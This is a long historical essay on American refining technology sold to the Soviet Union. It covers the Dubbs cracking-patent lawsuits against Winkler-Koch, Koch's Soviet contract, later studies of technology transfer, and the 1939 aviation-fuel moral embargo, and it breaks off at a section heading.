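The two sets of figures for Dubbs come from different judges. The more favorable set is from the Third Circuit's 1935 decision upholding his patent.

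Fuel oil forms so much coke that a refiner who fed it straight into a Dubbs furnace had to cut the run short. Gustav Egloff's 1925 patent added a second, cooler furnace to heat this heavy oil gently. The vapors went to the same separating vessel as the cracked oil, and what condensed from them became clean feed for the hot furnace. The Winkler-Koch stills at Enid had the same arrangement of two furnaces and one separator.

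Universal earned royalties on its patents rather than refining oil itself. By 1935 it had collected more than $33.5 million over seven years, and Shell alone had paid over $12 million. In 1930 Shell and Standard Oil of California bought the whole company for $25 million, about five years' royalties at the average rate. Refiners threatened this income when they bought similar plants from Winkler-Koch in Wichita and paid Universal nothing.

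### An argument about foam

Universal sued Winkler-Koch in 1929. In 1931 it also sued the Root Refining Company, one of the refiners using Winkler-Koch's kind of plant, and the court heard the two suits together. Both sides agreed that the cracking oil rushed through the plant's hot tubes as a foam, and that the vapor came out of the foam in the separator.

Root and Universal disagreed over three words in Dubbs's patent. The patent's claims described heating the oil in the first set of tubes "without substantial vaporization." Root's lawyers said that 50 to 58 percent of their oil turned to vapor before it left the furnace. If vaporization meant the formation of vapor, Root was doing what Dubbs had said he avoided, so it was not using his process. Universal replied that Dubbs had meant the release of vapor from the liquid. No vapor could escape from a foam moving at that speed, so on this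 reading nothing vaporized in Root's furnace either.

Warren Lewis, a professor of chemical engineering at MIT, where Koch had studied the subject, testified for Universal. He said vapor was bound to form in Dubbs's tubes, so Dubbs must have been thinking of its release. In *Universal Oil Products Co. v. Winkler-Koch Engineering Co* (1934), Judge Nields of the federal court in Delaware ruled for Universal on April 27, finding both patents valid and infringed. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling in June 1935 in an opinion by Judge J. Warren Davis. Davis thought it unlikely that shrewd businessmen would have paid Universal so much for an invalid patent. He also pointed out that Root itself had paid royalties from 1925 to 1930. In October the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

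Universal had meanwhile sued other refiners, including Globe Oil & Refining, which also used a Winkler-Koch plant. Globe won in the federal court in northern Illinois, in *Universal Oil Products Co. v. Globe Oil & Refining Co.* (1941). On appeal, two of the judges agreed that Globe had not infringed. A third thought that it had infringed the Dubbs patent, but that both patents were invalid. Two appeals courts now disagreed about much the same furnace, so the U.S. Supreme Court took the case.

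In May 1944 the justices sided with Globe. They read "without substantial vaporization" to mean that Dubbs wanted to prevent vapor from forming in the hot tubes as well as from escaping. The Patent Office had rejected his claims until he added the phrase, so it had to limit what the patent covered. Because Dubbs had not explained how to keep coke out of the hot tubes, they concluded that his patent covered only a process that cracked the oil mainly in the second, cooler set of tubes. In Globe's plant, about 85 percent of the oil by weight, and 95 percent by volume, was vapor in the furnace, so Winkler-Koch's process did not infringe the Dubbs patent. The justices held Egloff's patent invalid because adding the extra furnace was too obvious to count as an invention.

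The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that this reading conflicted with Dubbs's own sample run, which called for about 100 pounds of pressure and temperatures of up to 860 °F. Keeping oil that hot from vaporizing would have required much higher pressure. The justices answered that an experiment could not change the wording of a claim. Lewis's interpretation probably made more sense as chemistry, but patent owners are usually bound by the phrases they add to get a patent.

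Both patents had expired by the time of this ruling, Dubbs's in October 1938 and Egloff's in May 1942. The final ruling came fifteen years after the first suit, while building all fifteen Soviet units had taken about two years.

### The judge and the lawyer

By 1944 the 1935 ruling was also in doubt because of bribery allegations. In May 1941 Judge Davis stood trial for conspiring with a lawyer named Morgan Kaufman to obstruct justice, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. A few days later, lawyers for other refiners that Universal was suing told the appeals court that evidence from the trial pointed to bribery. They believed Kaufman had paid Davis to decide the Root appeal in Universal's favor. The evidence the court later examined included $10,000 that Kaufman had advanced to one of Davis's cousins in the second half of 1935. Universal denied any fraud.

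The inquiry went on for seven years, partly because the court mishandled it at first. A court-appointed investigator reported in 1943 that fraud had tainted the judgment, and in June 1944 the judges set it aside. They also ordered Universal to pay the accusing lawyers more than $150,000 in fees and expenses. In *Universal Oil Products Co v. Root Refining Co* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order on fees because the investigation had lacked the normal safeguards of a trial. It also said that a court could not take away a party's judgment without a proper hearing, but it did not decide whether anyone had bribed Davis. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit then temporarily restored the 1935 judgment and started again, with ten days of testimony before judges from outside its regular bench. The judgment was finally thrown out because of the bribery.

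This completely vindicated Koch, but it came far too late to affect the Soviet contract. The bribery concerned an appeal that Davis decided in 1935, about three years after the last of the fifteen units started running.

### Did the lawsuits send Koch to the Soviet Union?

The journalist Jane Mayer gave the common account in 2010: "Unable to succeed at home, Koch found work in the Soviet Union." Other writers add that big oil companies filed 44 lawsuits against him and that the litigation kept him from selling in the United States for several years.

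The timing is a problem for this account. Universal filed its first suit in 1929, the same year that Koch signed with the Soviets, according to his biographers. No court ruled against Winkler-Koch until April 1934. The firm was free to sell in the United States when it took the Soviet order and the whole time it was building the units.

Winkler-Koch did sell stills in the United States. The Champlin Refining Company of Enid, Oklahoma, installed two in 1929 and a third in 1931, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Universal had sued Winkler-Koch two years before the third was installed. A different patent-holding company sued Champlin, which won at trial. Root paid Universal royalties until 1930, and in 1931 Universal sued it for using a process much like Winkler-Koch's without a license. Root, at least, seems to have switched from Universal to Winkler-Koch while the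 case against Winkler-Koch was pending.

Even so, a lawsuit can do damage long before a court rules on it. A refiner who used an infringing process was also liable, so anyone who bought a still from Winkler-Koch in 1930 had to allow for legal fees and perhaps years of back royalties. Universal claimed that its opponents had formed a "patent club," which pooled money to defend any member Universal sued. The same lawyers, Arthur Denison, Bernhard Thiess and Thorley von Holst, appear for the defense in the Winkler-Koch, Root and Champlin cases. That fits the claim, but few lawyers probably understood cracking furnaces, so the refiners might have hired the same ones anyway. If the club existed, refiners thought the risk was serious enough to share the cost of defending against it.

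The lawsuits seem to have hurt more after 1934, once Universal had a judgment it could show others. The National Refining Company took a license because of the 1935 ruling, and Root settled and took a license in 1939.

The Soviet order was very large for a single customer, and Koch would have had good reason to want it even without the lawsuits. In 2016 Koch Industries, the company that grew out of his later oil business, produced records of 39 cracking units that his firm had helped build between 1928 and 1934, some of them in England and France. The company was responding to a book about a refinery he had worked on in Nazi Germany, and wanted to show that the refinery was one job among many. If the count is right, the fifteen Soviet units made up just under 40 percent of the total. The litigation probably made Koch more willing to travel and more dependent on the income, but the evidence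 does not support the claim that he had nowhere else to work.

Universal could not use its American patents to stop the Soviet plants, because a patent gives its owner rights only in the territory of the government that grants it. The Dubbs and Egloff patents also covered processes, not machines. To infringe one of them in 1930, someone had to crack oil in the patented way in the United States, and the Soviet furnaces were in places like Grozny. An American patent would not have applied in France either, so the explanation that writers on Koch often give, that the Soviet Union did not recognize intellectual property, isn't needed. Universal would have needed a Soviet patent and a Soviet court willing to enforce it against a state trust.

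Patent law therefore had the opposite effect of an export control. It made the technology riskier to use in the United States but left foreigners free to acquire it. Universal had no objection in principle to Soviet customers, and by 1938 it had its own contract to build a plant near Ufa.

Koch came home a convinced anti-communist, and in 1958 he helped found the John Birch Society, a right-wing group that saw communist infiltration in much of American public life. Mayer writes that Koch regretted the Soviet work after Stalin purged several of the engineers he had known there, by which time the units were already running.

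### Firms that needed customers

Koch was one of many Americans who sold designs and training to the Soviet state in these years. Their reasons are not obvious. Jiang and Weber note that the promised payments were small and that the Soviets often failed to make them. A seller also risked creating a competitor. When Ford renegotiated its agreement in 1935, it made the Soviets promise not to export the vehicles they had learned to build.

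Historians have long suspected that the Depression made American firms desperate enough to accept such terms. This is hard to test because the worst years of the Depression coincided with the first Soviet five-year plan, when the Soviet state was buying everything it could. A rise in the number of contracts could therefore reflect either American desperation or Soviet demand.

Jiang and Weber got around this by comparing places within the United States. They started from lists of American partners, most of which Soviet organizations had published as advertising, and found 173 firms. Then they looked up where each firm was based and when it had signed. They managed both for 118 firms, and 106 of those agreements fell between 1920 and 1936, the years for which they had county records of bank failures. They used the failures as a sign that local businesses were in financial trouble. The core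 of the study is one equation:

agreements in county *i* in year *t* = county effect + year effect + β × bank failures in county *i* in year *t* + error

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as Chicago's having more engineering firms than a farming county. The year effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once, including the five-year plan. The remaining variation shows whether a county signed more agreements in the years when its banks did unusually badly compared with banks elsewhere.

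More bank failures went with more Soviet agreements. The estimate of β is 0.007 when bank failures are measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much they typically vary. If bank failures rose by one standard deviation in 1,000 counties, American firms would sign about seven more Soviet agreements that year. Across different versions of the calculation, the figure ranges from six to thirteen. That is noticeable next to 106 agreements in seventeen years, though bank failures would rise that much in 1,000 counties at once only in a very bad year.

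The result holds if any one of the six cities with the most agreements is left out, but without Chicago the estimate drops from 0.007 to 0.004. A causal reading also assumes that no other local misfortune both closed banks and independently led firms to seek Soviet business.

Jiang and Weber also tried to isolate the part of the problem that began with the banks. They used the size and net worth of each state's banks in 1929 to predict how far deposits and lending would shrink by 1932, and found that states with a larger predicted drop gained more Soviet agreements. The raw data for the 48 states show almost no connection between the two, so this finding depends heavily on the method of prediction and is weaker evidence than the county results.

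Financial distress still leaves a large part of the trade unexplained. The study controls for year, which removes the effect of the five-year plan but also the nationwide effect of the Depression, so it cannot show how many agreements the slump produced overall. About a third of the agreements that Jiang and Weber could date are from 1929, more than from any other year, and the stock market did not crash until late October. Ford, DuPont and International General Electric all signed that year, and none of them was desperate. Counties with more Russian nationals were also more likely to have a firm on the list, perhaps because someone there knew the language or had contacts. Jiang and Weber conclude that financial distress was probably far from the only important factor.

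The calculations about bank failures leave out Winkler-Koch because its agreement could not be dated. If Koch signed in 1929, the Depression cannot explain why he did. It may explain why the firm completed the order, since the American customers who might have replaced the Soviet ones were cutting back while the fifteen units were being built. An American official who wanted to stop the sale in 1930 would have had to tell a small firm with an expensive lawsuit and a shrinking home market to give up the largest order it had.

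## 1932 to 1939: what Soviet industry could and could not copy

The American refinery engineers went home in 1932 and 1933, leaving finished plants and Russian crews who had run the stills through their acceptance tests. A few Germans stayed on under individual contracts that paid in rubles. Soviet leaders had not meant to keep buying plants forever. American Heritage describes them as "always fearful of dependence on the capitalist world," and the obvious remedy was for Soviet industry to build the next refineries itself.

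The government assigned machine shops at Baku, Grozny, Podolsk and other towns to the oil industry, and they began making refinery equipment from imported designs. According to Sutton, they made little progress because the work was too heavy for the shops and their workers. His account is consistent with Soviet archival evidence in *Attempts of Forcing Oil Production on the Eve of the Great Patriotic War* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2020) that the country opened less new refining capacity under the second five-year plan (1933 to 1937) than under the first, when foreign firms did much of the building.

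The fuel was also so poor that the country was getting only 60 percent use out of its tractors, according to figures from an April 1933 meeting of the oil administration. Russian crews could keep the imported units running, but that is only the first stage of absorbing the technology.

### The Americans come back

In 1936 the Soviet government called back the American refinery builders, including Universal Oil Products and Winkler-Koch, which had spent years fighting each other in court.

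Under a contract of July 10, 1936, the Petroleum Engineering Company of Tulsa and the McKee Corporation agreed to expand the refinery at Baku. For $178,780 they sold drawings, materials, equipment and assistance for units that would process 24 million cubic feet of natural gas a day, stabilize the gasoline, and separate out butane and propane. The control instruments were American originals from the Brown Instrument Company, although Soviet factories made copies under an agreement with Brown. The buyers may not have trusted the copies in a new plant. In 1939 the job was still 80 percent done.

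### Three companies at Ufa

The biggest American effort went into the region between the Volga and the Urals, which officials called the Second Baku. Gubkin and Serebrovsky had repeatedly warned the government that keeping nearly all the oil industry in the south was a military danger. At Ufa, near the Urals, three American companies each built part of one complex.

Alco Products, a division of the American Locomotive Company, built the refinery. The refinery had a distillation unit, a cracking plant, a reformer (which heats weak gasoline to raise its octane number), a unit for redistilling the product and another for cleaning it with acid. The contract cost about $2.5 million, only $1 million of it for equipment. Most of the rest presumably paid for design, supervision and training. Five Alco engineers stayed at Ufa until the plant began producing in 1937, and they reported that the secret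 police were in "absolute control."

The Lummus company of New York built cracking and reforming units to make 500,000 tons of 66-octane gasoline a year, about a fifth of what the Soviet Union had used in 1936. In April 1939 only four of the six units were running.

Gasoline of 66 octane was good enough for trucks. For military aircraft, the government hired Universal in 1938 to build a plant near Ufa that would make 95-octane gasoline, the first of its type in the Soviet Union. The process starts with the small olefins in the gas that cracking units give off. Polymerization joins two of them into one larger olefin, and hydrogenation then adds hydrogen to remove the double bond:

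2 C₄H₈ → C₈H₁₆

C₈H₁₆ + H₂ → C₈H₁₈

The product is iso-octane, a branched form of octane that resists knocking so well that engineers use it to define 100 on the octane scale.

Universal's plant depended on several others. The Alco and Lummus units were to supply the raw material for polymerization, and 85-octane gasoline was to come from Grozny and Saratov, where Universal was building polymerization plants. Those plants were only about 60 percent complete when the company's engineers left in 1940.

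Some of the trouble at Ufa began before the Americans arrived, when Soviet engineers changed the plant's design. They replaced the planned centrifugal refining process with a new chemical process from a firm in Kansas. Meredith, an engineer on the Alco job, considered the new process experimental and poorly suited to the local crude. He said he spent his entire stay insisting that they build the plant according to plan and leave out their "so-called improvements." He warned that if they didn't, Alco would take no responsibility for the result.

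Alco had also designed the refinery without a sample of the oil it would process. Meredith had heard that the crude was high in sulfur and water, and if so, he expected the new process to have great difficulty with it. The oil was to arrive through a 200-kilometer pipeline with no pumping stations along the way. The pipeline also had no expansion joints, despite the region's extreme temperature swings, so Meredith predicted continuous leaks.

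Sutton blames the lack of a crude sample on a deep and "completely unfounded" distrust of foreigners, and withholding it does look self-defeating. The changes to the design are harder to judge, because the only account of them comes from the contractor's side. The Soviet engineers had replaced one American process with a newer one, so they were at least keeping up with foreign work and making their own choices. Engineers who want to design refineries eventually have to start changing designs. But Alco guaranteed the plant only if it was built as drawn, which protected the buyer's money and also gave the Soviet engineers a reason not to experiment.

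### How much was foreign?

Sutton estimated the share of Soviet capacity that foreign firms had both designed and built, leaving out tsarist plants from the 1945 figures:

| Type of plant | 1932 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries | 77.5% | no figure |
| Lubricating-oil plants | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| Cracking plants | 91.6% | 94.7% |

His data were incomplete, as he warned, because refineries kept changing their names and usable Soviet records hardly existed. But the percentages agreed with an unpublished Soviet construction plan from 1935.

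Sutton's method probably overstates the foreign share. In 1938 an American embassy official toured Batum and counted four Winkler-Koch, four Jenkins and four Foster-Wheeler stills. That was six more than Sutton could account for, and because he had no report of Soviet construction there, he inferred that American companies had built all six. But Azneft had bought two double Jenkins units for Batum years earlier. If the official counted each half separately, the four Jenkins stills were those two units.

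The table also has no category for Soviet designs. Sutton labeled everything that foreigners had not built as Soviet construction "using foreign design," so a plant that Russian engineers had designed themselves would count as a copy.

Even so, only enormous errors would change the general picture. If he missed half of all Soviet-built cracking capacity, foreign firms still built about 85 percent of the 1932 total. The Soviet share also fell from 8.4 percent to 5.3 percent. If the two Shukhov-Kapelyushnikov units made up the whole Soviet share in both years, total capacity grew from 25 million barrels a year to about 40 million while Soviet builders added no cracking units of their own.

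### Coal cutters and cracking furnaces

Coal mining started from a similar position. Until about 1930 nearly all the machinery in Soviet mines came from abroad, and three American consulting firms were reorganizing the mines. One of them, Stuart, James and Cooke, held eleven contracts between 1926 and early 1931. All three firms had left by 1933. Within a year or two the mines were receiving Soviet-made machinery, including copies of a coal cutter from the American Sullivan company. Output per worker grew by 6.3 percent a year between 1928 and 1932, and by 10.7 percent a year over the next five years.

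The copying was far from complete in 1940, when much of the mines' underground equipment still came from abroad. Sutton thought that Soviet factories had probably made only about half of the machinery in use by 1942 or 1943. Planners also ignored some of the advice they had paid for. American engineers designed many coal-cleaning plants, but the Soviets built none of them. In 1931 the railroads hauled two million tons of ash and dirt along with the coal. Still, unlike the refineries, the mines managed without the American consultants.

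Precision probably explains part of the difference. At Zaporozhe in Ukraine, where an American firm was installing a rolling mill, its chief engineer complained that Soviet mechanics ignored the tolerances on the drawings. Many of the parts they had made failed a test in December 1936. A badly made coal cutter can be repaired when it breaks down, but a badly made pump on a cracking unit can spray out oil hot enough to catch fire on contact with air.

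Factories also had far more practice with coal cutters, because mines need large numbers of the same machine, whereas the country's 23 foreign cracking units came from several makers.

The parts of a large plant also depend on one another. A Soviet agent in Germany, buying equipment for the Magnitogorsk steelworks, ignored the specifications and chose larger gas-cleaning machines than the American design called for. The pipes, water lines, foundations and buildings no longer fit. Anyone copying a refinery faces the same sort of problem if they change one part, perhaps because the right pump isn't available.

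Soviet engineers did much better with steelworks, so size and heat alone did not determine what they could copy. When an American company built the first section of the Kuznetsk works in Siberia, Soviet factories supplied little more than slag ladles, a generator and some small motors. Soviet supervisors then ran construction of the second section, which used more Soviet-made copies and needed foreigners only for the imported machines. By 1938 the state's design institute for metallurgy had produced its own large blast furnace without foreign help.

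High pressure was not an absolute barrier either. In 1933 Soviet engineers built a commercial version of the Ramzin boiler, a Soviet invention that worked at 2,000 pounds per square inch, four times the pressure in a Winkler-Koch furnace. But the boiler heated water, which does not form coke as oil does in a cracking furnace.

Refiners also had to meet changing fuel requirements. By 1938, even a perfect copy of a 1930 cracking unit would have made gasoline that the air force could not use, whereas a mine could still use much the same coal cutter as in 1930.

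### A Soviet process that waited until 1941

Soviet chemists understood cracking well. The oil institute at Grozny grew from 89 people in January 1930 to 355 by the end of the first five-year plan, according to Daukaev and colleagues, and its cracking laboratory regularly studied how the foreign units there performed.

Two other researchers, K. K. Dubrovay and A. B. Scheinman, developed their own process, which cracked oil as a vapor with some oxidation. In experiments in 1937 it raised the octane number to 81 or 82, compared with 58 to 62 from the imported units. Tests at the air force's research institute in July 1938 reached 89 to 90. This does not necessarily contradict Sutton's claim that the Soviets could not make 87-octane fuel, since he was writing about refineries and these were trials.

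Some senior officials in the oil commissariat opposed the project. They preferred Houdry's catalytic method and pointed out that American experts disliked aromatics (ring-shaped hydrocarbons) in fuel for high-powered engines. The Academy of Sciences endorsed the Soviet process in January 1938, but the officials called it a step backward. A deputy commissar finally approved the design of a plant in May 1941, a month before the German invasion.

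Bodrova and colleagues sympathize with the scientists. But the officials had a point, because a good octane number in a trial doesn't show that a plant can run for weeks without clogging, and refiners elsewhere moved to catalytic cracking. Preferring Houdry's method still did not give the country a plant that used it. The Grozny institute started the first Soviet pilot unit for catalytic cracking on May 1, 1946, thirteen years after Sun Oil had taken up the process.

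### Did all of it come from the West?

Sutton claimed much more than his refinery figures can support. He wrote that a systematic search had found only two major native technologies in Soviet industry for the years 1930 to 1945, a synthetic rubber and the Ramzin boiler. Apart from these and a handful of lesser designs, he claimed, everything came from the West.

Reviewers admired Sutton's evidence more than his conclusions. In a review of *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1917 to 1930*, the first volume of the series, Michael Dohan of the California Institute of Technology agreed that Soviet modernization in the 1920s relied almost entirely on Western technology. But he rejected the idea that this technology was the single most important source of Soviet growth as "unsubstantiated". It clearly helped restore output in oil, transportation and mining, but market forces and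 expansionary policies also contributed to growth in the rest of the economy, and Sutton had not weighed those.

Dohan also objected to the finding that Western aid reached 90 to 98 percent of the economy. The figure depends on how the economy is divided into sectors, and a sector counts as aided whether it received one consultant or a hundred factories. The share of output that depended on foreign help would be a better measure. The cracking percentages avoid this problem because they measure capacity.

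The *Slavic Review* review of Sutton's second volume (1972) praised it for carefully documenting how critical Western technology was in "the high-priority sectors." That claim is narrower than Sutton's, and it describes the oil industry well.

*Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, the congressional report, attributes most industrial growth up to 1941 to Western plants, but it cites Sutton for this period, so it is not independent support. It also describes how much the tsars had relied on foreigners. In 1912, only 55 percent of the machinery sold in Russia, by value, was made there. Sutton saw dependence as a symptom of socialism, but Dohan suggested that the Soviet program might instead show how quickly a backward socialist economy could absorb advanced technology.

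Researchers in the 1970s tried to settle the question with models of the whole economy and got conflicting answers. They had no access to the accounts of individual Soviet enterprises.

### Finnish loggers in Karelia

In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (2025), Markevich and Santavirta used such accounts to study the largest single recruitment of Western workers in this period. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent, many of them loggers, went to Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border. They signed two-year contracts and brought tools, trucks and tractors. The neighboring Northern Region also depended on timber but received none of these workers.

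The study follows 384 wood-processing enterprises in the two regions, with some gaps, from 1925 to 1938. An enterprise counts as exposed if North Americans settled within 15 kilometers of it. The main calculation has this form:

log of output per worker = enterprise effect + year effect + controls + β × (exposed, after 1932) + error

The enterprise and year effects work like the county and year effects in Jiang and Weber's equation. The estimate of β is 0.48, which means exposure raised output per worker by e^0.48 − 1, or 62 percent. The margin of error is wide, from about 20 to 117 percent. Before the North Americans arrived, the exposed enterprises were not improving significantly faster than the others. The gap opened in 1933 and lasted through 1938, by which time many of the North Americans had left or fallen victim to Stalin's purges.

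Officials may have sent the specialists to enterprises that were about to improve anyway. To account for this, Markevich and Santavirta predicted where the specialists would settle from distance to the border and from secret police restrictions on foreigners. The police wanted to keep foreigners away from the White Sea Canal, where prisoners were working, and from two strategic districts. These restrictions had no obvious connection with how well a sawmill ran. With this method, the estimated gain rose to between 90 and 100 percent.

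Without adjustments for forced labor and other policies of the time, the estimate of β is about 40 percent smaller. The study finds no reliable gain across all industries combined.

The North Americans made up at most 8 percent of Karelia's wood-processing workforce. To raise average output by 62 percent on their own, each would have had to produce almost nine times as much as a local worker, so the local workers must have improved. One training course combined 200 hours of theory with 600 hours of practice, and by the end of 1935 such training had produced about 500 junior forestry managers. In 1934 a plant in Petrozavodsk, the Karelian capital, also began copying the Canadian axe, which became known as the Onegan axe.

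The gains were larger where more of the local people could read. Output per worker rose by 39 percent in a district with average literacy and by 94 percent in one where the literacy rate was 11 percentage points higher. The newcomers spoke Finnish, which many Karelians could understand, and little or no Russian. In districts with average literacy but no speakers of Finnish or a related language, the estimated gain was essentially zero.

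### Soviet teachers in Chinese steel plants

The Karelian study cannot separate the effects of the training and the equipment, because the two arrived together. A later Soviet program happened to separate them. The Soviet steel industry had copied its standard blast furnace from an American firm, and by the 1950s it was building some of the best in the world and supplying them to China.

The plan covered 304 Chinese steel plants. Each was to duplicate a Soviet plant and receive Soviet machinery and visits from Soviet experts, who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machinery. By then 98 plants had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and were running on older Chinese machinery.

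*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2024) followed all three groups of plants until 2000. The plants had been similar in size, output and location beforehand, and delays and politics had largely decided what each plant received. Seven years after delivery, plants with only Soviet equipment made 12 percent more steel than plants with neither equipment nor training, but that advantage had disappeared after twenty years. Plants that had also received training were ahead of the equipment-only plants by 7.9 percent after two years, 19.1 percent after twenty and 48.7 percent after forty.

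Three of the plants were supposed to duplicate the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou got its furnace and its experts, while Tangshan got its furnace but the experts had to go home before they could visit. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and it was never replaced. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made.

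China was under a Western embargo until 1978, so its plants had little foreign help for almost two decades after the split. During that time, the plants whose staff had been trained developed new steelmaking processes and adopted modern machinery, which eventually replaced the Soviet equipment. Plants that had received only equipment did no better at this than plants that had received nothing.

The figures come from the plants' reports to the state, and managers in a command economy have reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li answer that industry peers checked these reports and that the government used them internally. A more basic limitation is that no plant received training without equipment, so the study cannot measure the effect of know-how alone.

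### From wood and steel to oil

Logging has little in common with refining. Any factory with a forge can copy an axe, and Karelian forestry was so unproductive that simple improvements made a large difference. The findings on literacy and language probably apply to refining, because a refinery crew also has to read instructions and understand whoever explains the valves. The Americans at Grozny and Ufa had no equivalent of the Finnish-speaking Karelians.

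Steel is a closer match, since it also involves large, hot, expensive plants that are easy to run badly. The Soviet experts in China were expected to stay for three years on average, and they taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as planning methods. Winkler-Koch's operators mainly taught Russian crews to run the units. If oil worked like steel, this difference in training would explain why Soviet refineries kept running after 1932 but made so little progress on their own. However, the Chinese study measures the plants' steel output, so it doesn't show whether more training would have enabled the workshops at Podolsk to build a cracking furnace.

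Training also helps only if the trained people stay and have serious work to do. The Chinese steel plants apparently kept their managers and skilled workers even through the Cultural Revolution, but the Soviet oil industry wasted many of its own. Young engineers came back enthusiastic from further training in the United States, but Bodrova and colleagues report that their superiors received them coldly and gave them no serious work. Many were later victims of Stalin's repression. In September 1937 the police arrested Mikhail Barinov, the head of the industry, and they took more than fifty people from a single building known as the oilmen's house. Serebrovsky was also a victim of the purges.

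## 1939 to 1945: the American embargo on aviation-fuel technology and its reversal

Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki on November 30, 1939, the first day of the war against Finland. American engineers were still building refineries in the Soviet Union that winter, and no American law prohibited this. On December 2 the Roosevelt administration asked American manufacturers not to sell aircraft to countries that bombed civilians. On December 20 the State Department extended this request to the technology for making high-quality aviation gasoline.

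### A request without legal force

This was a moral embargo, a government request that firms not sell certain goods or information. The State Department had first used this method against Japan. On July 1, 1938, according to the U.S. government's *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, the department told aircraft manufacturers and exporters that it strongly opposed selling planes to countries whose forces attacked civilians from the air. No law required the firms to comply, but aircraft exports to Japan stopped.

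The December requests covered airplanes, aeronautical equipment and the materials needed to build them, which officials took to include aluminum and molybdenum. For aviation gasoline, they covered "plans, plants, manufacturing rights or technical information," as quoted in *Memorandum by Mr. Leander B. Lovell of the Division of Trade Agreements*. This included everything Soviet buyers had been paying for, know-how as well as pumps and drawings.

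American officials told manufacturers that the embargo was aimed at the Soviet Union and Japan, according to *The Soviet-American Trade Relations in the Interial Period* (Simonov, 2026), a study based largely on Soviet archives and American diplomatic papers. Umansky, the Soviet envoy in Washington, thought the only real target was the Soviet Union. On December 4, 1939, he complained to Moscow that the White House was encouraging journalists to read the embargo that way and that nobody was mentioning Japan (*The Telegram of the Plenipotentiary of the USSR in the USA*, 1939).

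Exporters seem to have complied. The Northern Advocate's *Only 2 Barrels Of U.S. Aviation Petrol Sent To Russia* (1940) reported that between the attack on Finland and the end of January 1940 they had sent Russia just two barrels of aviation gasoline, both for laboratory use. But this is weak evidence of self-restraint, because Soviet demand was small to begin with. Loy Henderson, assistant chief of the State Department's European division, explained in *Certain Factors Affecting Soviet-American Relations* in the summer of 1940 that the Soviet Union had never bought much American aviation fuel, and that what it did buy was for experiments. Soviet planners wanted to make the fuel themselves, so the part of the request that mattered to them concerned plants and engineers.

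### Ordinary gasoline and lubricating oil

The government had justified the embargo as a response to the bombing of civilians, so it asked firms to withhold only what helped aircraft fly. The embargo did not cover ordinary gasoline for trucks and tractors, or the plants that made it. Henderson saw no reason for the Lummus company to stop building gasoline plants in the Soviet Union, or for the Max B. Miller company to stop building lubricating-oil plants there. The companies could even take on new plants, provided they sent no American personnel.

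He didn't explain that condition, but he may have been thinking of the safety of Americans in wartime, since the embassy in Moscow was having trouble protecting them. The condition would have let Soviet buyers have the equipment without the people who knew how to start it.

Washington also had commercial reasons to keep the embargo narrow. Under the trade agreement then in force, the Soviet Union had promised to buy at least $40 million of American goods in a year, and Lovell reported that it had bought more than $60 million in nine months. Henderson thought the Soviet Union had perhaps been America's best customer for machine tools over the past decade. American firms also shipped ordinary gasoline to Vladivostok, though the volume fell from 1,544,000 barrels in 1937 to 844,000 in 1939. In 1940 this trade nearly stopped for lack of ships. Henderson noted in *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief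 of the Division of European Affairs (Henderson)* that Umansky telephoned him to protest when the Maritime Commission refused to let a single tanker carry low-octane gasoline to the Soviet Far East. The commission later relented.

The line between ordinary and aviation products in a refinery is hard to draw. At Ufa, the Lummus units that Henderson was content to see finished were supposed to supply raw material for Universal's aviation-gasoline plant, which the embargo covered. Henderson described Miller's product as ordinary lubricating oil, but Miller spoke of "additional aviation lubricating oil plants" when he discussed future Soviet orders. On July 26, 1940, the government began requiring a license to export aviation-grade lubricating oil. In the following week, Henderson was still willing to let an American firm build the Soviet Union a lubricating-oil plant.

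### The recall of the engineers

In late December 1939, employees of the Miller company at Grozny asked to go to Moscow to renew their passports at the American embassy. Soviet officials suspected they were planning to leave for good. The officials promised transport, then said there was none, and finally told the engineers, falsely, that the embassy had agreed to other arrangements, so the trip was unnecessary. Meanwhile the Soviet import agency telegraphed the company in the United States, asking it to order its men to stay until the plant was running. Sutton's *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1930-1945* recounts the affair from the embassy's reports.

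The Soviet side soon conceded that Americans were free to travel. On December 29 the embassy reported a conversation with Vladimir Potemkin, a deputy foreign commissar whom Sutton mistakes for the ambassador. Potemkin was worried about the money his government had invested in plants that five Americans were supervising. He particularly wanted Rasmussen, who was in charge of building Universal's polymerization unit at Grozny, to stay until his contract ended.

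This appeal does not confirm that Soviet engineers could not duplicate American refining technology, although Sutton takes it that way. Rasmussen's unit was of a new type and little more than half built. Any owner would be alarmed to lose the man in charge at that stage, and an American refiner might have made the same appeal.

Miller's plant at Batum is better evidence because it was finished. Early in 1940 Miller flew to Washington to ask what to do about his six engineers at Batum. The Soviet crew apparently could not start the plant without them, according to Henderson's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Miller thought he had met the letter of his contract and could legally bring everyone home, but that to meet its spirit he would have to leave them long enough to get the plant into full operation. He expected the Soviet authorities to keep asking for extensions, because their own operating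 engineers could not run it. Miller was a contractor giving his opinion of a customer, but he had little reason to invent a problem that was keeping his men in a place he wanted them to leave.

Miller offered to withdraw them at once if he could tell the Soviet government that the State Department had asked him to. Henderson replied that the department could make no such request, and advised Miller to set a firm date and give fair notice. Miller settled on about June 1.

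He also told Henderson that friends at Shell were pressing him to join other lubricating-oil companies in asking for the embargo to be widened to cover lubricating oil and technical assistance in making it. He had resisted, but he worried that people would call his company disloyal. Henderson did not record Shell's reasons, but either of two facts could explain the pressure. Shell was an Anglo-Dutch company, and Britain was at war with Germany, which was buying Soviet oil. Shell was also one of the oil companies that owned Universal, and the existing embargo had ended Universal's Soviet work but not Miller's.

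### Fifteen engineers at the Wright factory

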